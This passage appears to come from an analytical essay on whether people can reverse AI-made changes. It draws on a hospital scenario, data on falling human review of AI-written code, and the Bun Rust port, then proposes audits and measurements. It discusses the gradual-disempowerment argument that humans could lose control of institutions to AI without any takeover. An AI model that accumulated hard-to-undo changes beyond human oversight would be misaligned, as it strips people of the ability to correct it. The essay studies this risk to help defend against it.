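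The hospital's staff would have to study a new arrangement instead of a translation, and an AI may work so fast that they have little time to do so.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this pressure at a software company that wanted to double its engineers' output with AI. Monthly pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting them, rose from 21.2 to 44.3 per active developer between early 2025 and April 2026. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

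| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one. If the percentages apply to the same periods, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were examining more changes in total but a smaller share.

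The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed roughly flat, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. That is somewhat reassuring, but the share measures how often developers chose to undo changes, not how hard it was. Removing last week's change is also easier than removing last year's. The study covers one company that was enthusiastic about AI and had many new projects, and it didn't test anyone's understanding.

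Other research on understanding is mixed. He and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated code weakened developers' understanding and sense of ownership. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers found code that others had written with AI no harder to maintain. Some people at AI companies have largely stopped reading the code that AI writes. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

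### Work built on top of a change

Sumner doesn't discuss going back to Zig, but his figures allow a rough estimate of the effort. On the day he accepted the translation, the old code was still in storage and he hadn't released the new version. An engineer could probably have restored the old version within a day without any AI, by reversing the merge and rerunning the tests.

When Sumner published his account in July, the Rust version fixed 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig version. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had run on it since 17 June, and Willison (2026) concluded that the Rust version was in use on millions of devices. Going back to the stored Zig code might still take only a day or so, but it would bring back all 128 bugs.

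To keep the fixes, engineers would have to write them again in Zig. Some would be difficult, because Rust automatically cleans up memory in places where a Zig programmer must remember to do it. The team had once tried to fix a group of memory leaks in Zig and given up, partly for this reason. After another year or two of new features, the job might be almost as much work as translating the whole program back. Going by Sumner's estimate for doing the original translation by hand, that would take three engineers a year, whereas an AI might do it in a couple of weeks. Sumner's AI translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

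The port, which people could easily have undone at first, would then be close to an action only an AI could undo, even though the old code was in storage the whole time. The hospital staff would face the same problem if they wanted their old records back without losing a year of bookings.

But AI has also made some decisions easier to reverse. Sumner writes that until very recently, choosing a programming language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun. Without AI, he says, his team would never have done the port and would have kept fixing the same kinds of bugs indefinitely. A supporter of the actor-relative view could fairly say that a rule against such changes would have left the team stuck with its original choice. The team needs continued access to a capable AI to keep the ability to change languages.

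### Twenty reversible changes

Even if skills and understanding stay the same, changes can accumulate until people can't undo them together. Suppose the hospital's AI makes 20 changes, each of which would take 10 staff-weeks to undo, and the hospital can spare 50 staff-weeks a year for such work. One change would take about a fifth of a year. All 20 would take

$$\frac{20\times10}{50}=4\ \text{years}$$

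A manager could truthfully approve each of the 20 actions as "reversible by staff within three months" even if the hospital would need years to recover from all 20 together.

This matters only if the hospital might want to reverse many of them at once. If each had an independent 10% chance of needing reversal in a given year, the hospital would expect to reverse two, and 50 staff-weeks would have about a 99% chance of being enough. But all 20 might need reversing for the same reason if the hospital discovered that the AI had been faulty all along, or if a regulator banned it, and the hospital would overlook that possibility if it approved each change on its own record.

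The calculation also assumes that undoing one change doesn't make the next harder to undo. That is reasonable if the staff remove the newest change first, as an undo command does. If they want to remove only the oldest and keep the other 19, they must adjust everything that depends on it. If this adds one staff-week for each later change, the work increases from 10 staff-weeks to 29.

The hospital could limit the total number of such changes outstanding as well as judging each one. If it wanted to be able to reverse everything within a year, it could have no more than five outstanding at once. Before approving a sixth, it would need to add staff, find a way to undo the existing ones with less work, or deliberately decide that it would never want to reverse one of them. Each outstanding change also weakens the hospital's bargaining position, because it makes the AI harder to do without.

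### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part, for example as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. Competition encourages each organisation to keep replacing people even if everyone would prefer to stop, and losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist in another. People who have lost economic power, for example, may find it harder to get laws passed that would restore it.

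The 20 changes illustrate one part of this argument, that a series of steps can be irreversible even if each step alone is reversible. They don't show that a society would take enough steps, or that it would lose control of its institutions if it did.

Critics can reply that people could protect themselves in new ways by asking capable AI assistants to warn them when they were losing influence, negotiate for them and reverse harmful changes. People would still own property and vote, and a slow loss of influence would give them time to respond. They might also stay in charge of AI systems whose work they couldn't do themselves, just as a minister can govern without being able to do her civil servants' jobs.

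This reply is strong if the assistants are reliable and widely available. It is weaker if people want to reverse course because they no longer trust their AI systems, or if a few companies control the best ones. A minister can also replace one civil servant with another, but the hospital may have no trained staff who could take over from its AI. The dispute therefore depends a good deal on whether people keep some ability to act without AI, or can at least choose among AI systems that don't share the same faults.

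### Open models

The choice among AI systems is probably getting better. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are published so that others can download it and run it on their own computers. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, as measured by an index that combines many tests of ability. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

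The gap is larger for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, and a September finding that they were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. None of these figures measures skill at restoring databases, but they suggest that if only one company's AI can undo an action today, an open model may be able to within a year.

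A hospital that depends on a single supplier could reduce that dependence by keeping a copy of an open model on its own server, where the developer couldn't withdraw it, raise its price or retire it. The model might even satisfy the version of human reversibility that lets people use machines they control, if the hospital had suitable computers and a rehearsal showed that the model could do the work.

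But if each new closed model made changes that only a model of similar ability could undo, open models would always be unable to undo some recent changes. With five changes a year and open models seven months behind, they couldn't undo the latest three. Older changes would become easier for open models to undo, unless later work added difficulty faster than the models improved.

Open models don't reduce dependence on AI in general. The staff would still need 280 days to restore the records without AI, and a cheap, convenient model might give them even less reason to practise. The open model also wouldn't help the hospital if a regulator barred all AI systems from altering medical records, or if it made the same mistakes as the original AI.

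### Measurements that would settle the matter

The hospital could separate the three causes of loss by repeating its rehearsal a year later under different conditions. Suppose, as an invented example, that three teams of similar experience did so with the acting AI turned off and got these results.

| System to restore from | Help available | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A copy from the day of approval | None | 6 days |
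| The current system | None | 30 days |
| The current system | Someone who understands its design | 20 days |

The restoration originally took four days. The first team faced that same task, so about two days of the delay would come from faded skills. Explaining the design saved 10 days, so another 10 would come from poor understanding. The other 14 would come mainly from later work. In that case, the hospital would do better to limit what other departments build on the new records than to pay for more training.

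A comprehension audit would be an easier way to test understanding. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select a piece of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it until they could. They could answer as a group, and wouldn't have to explain an AI model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. Passing would show that the hospital's staff understood their new records, but not that they could restore the old ones by a deadline.

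To test whether AI makes the problem worse, researchers could pick random accepted changes, some a week old and some a year old, from a company like the one He and colleagues studied, and ask developers to remove each one without AI while keeping all later work. Human-written changes would probably also become harder to remove with age. If AI-written changes became harder to remove at the same rate, the difficulty would come from later work in general, and AI would matter mainly because it makes more changes. If the difficulty grew faster for AI-written changes, poor understanding would be the more likely cause.

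A better version of the colonoscopy study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, test their unaided detection regularly, and then take the AI away for several months. If unaided detection recovered quickly, a hospital could let some skills lapse and retrain people when it needed those skills, if it could wait that long. The case for regular practice would be stronger if recovery were slow.

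Researchers could also test each new open model on restorations that only the best closed models had managed, and record how many months passed before an open model succeeded. They should run the tests on systems that people are still using and changing, because a model that can restore a frozen copy from last year may fail on the version the hospital uses now.
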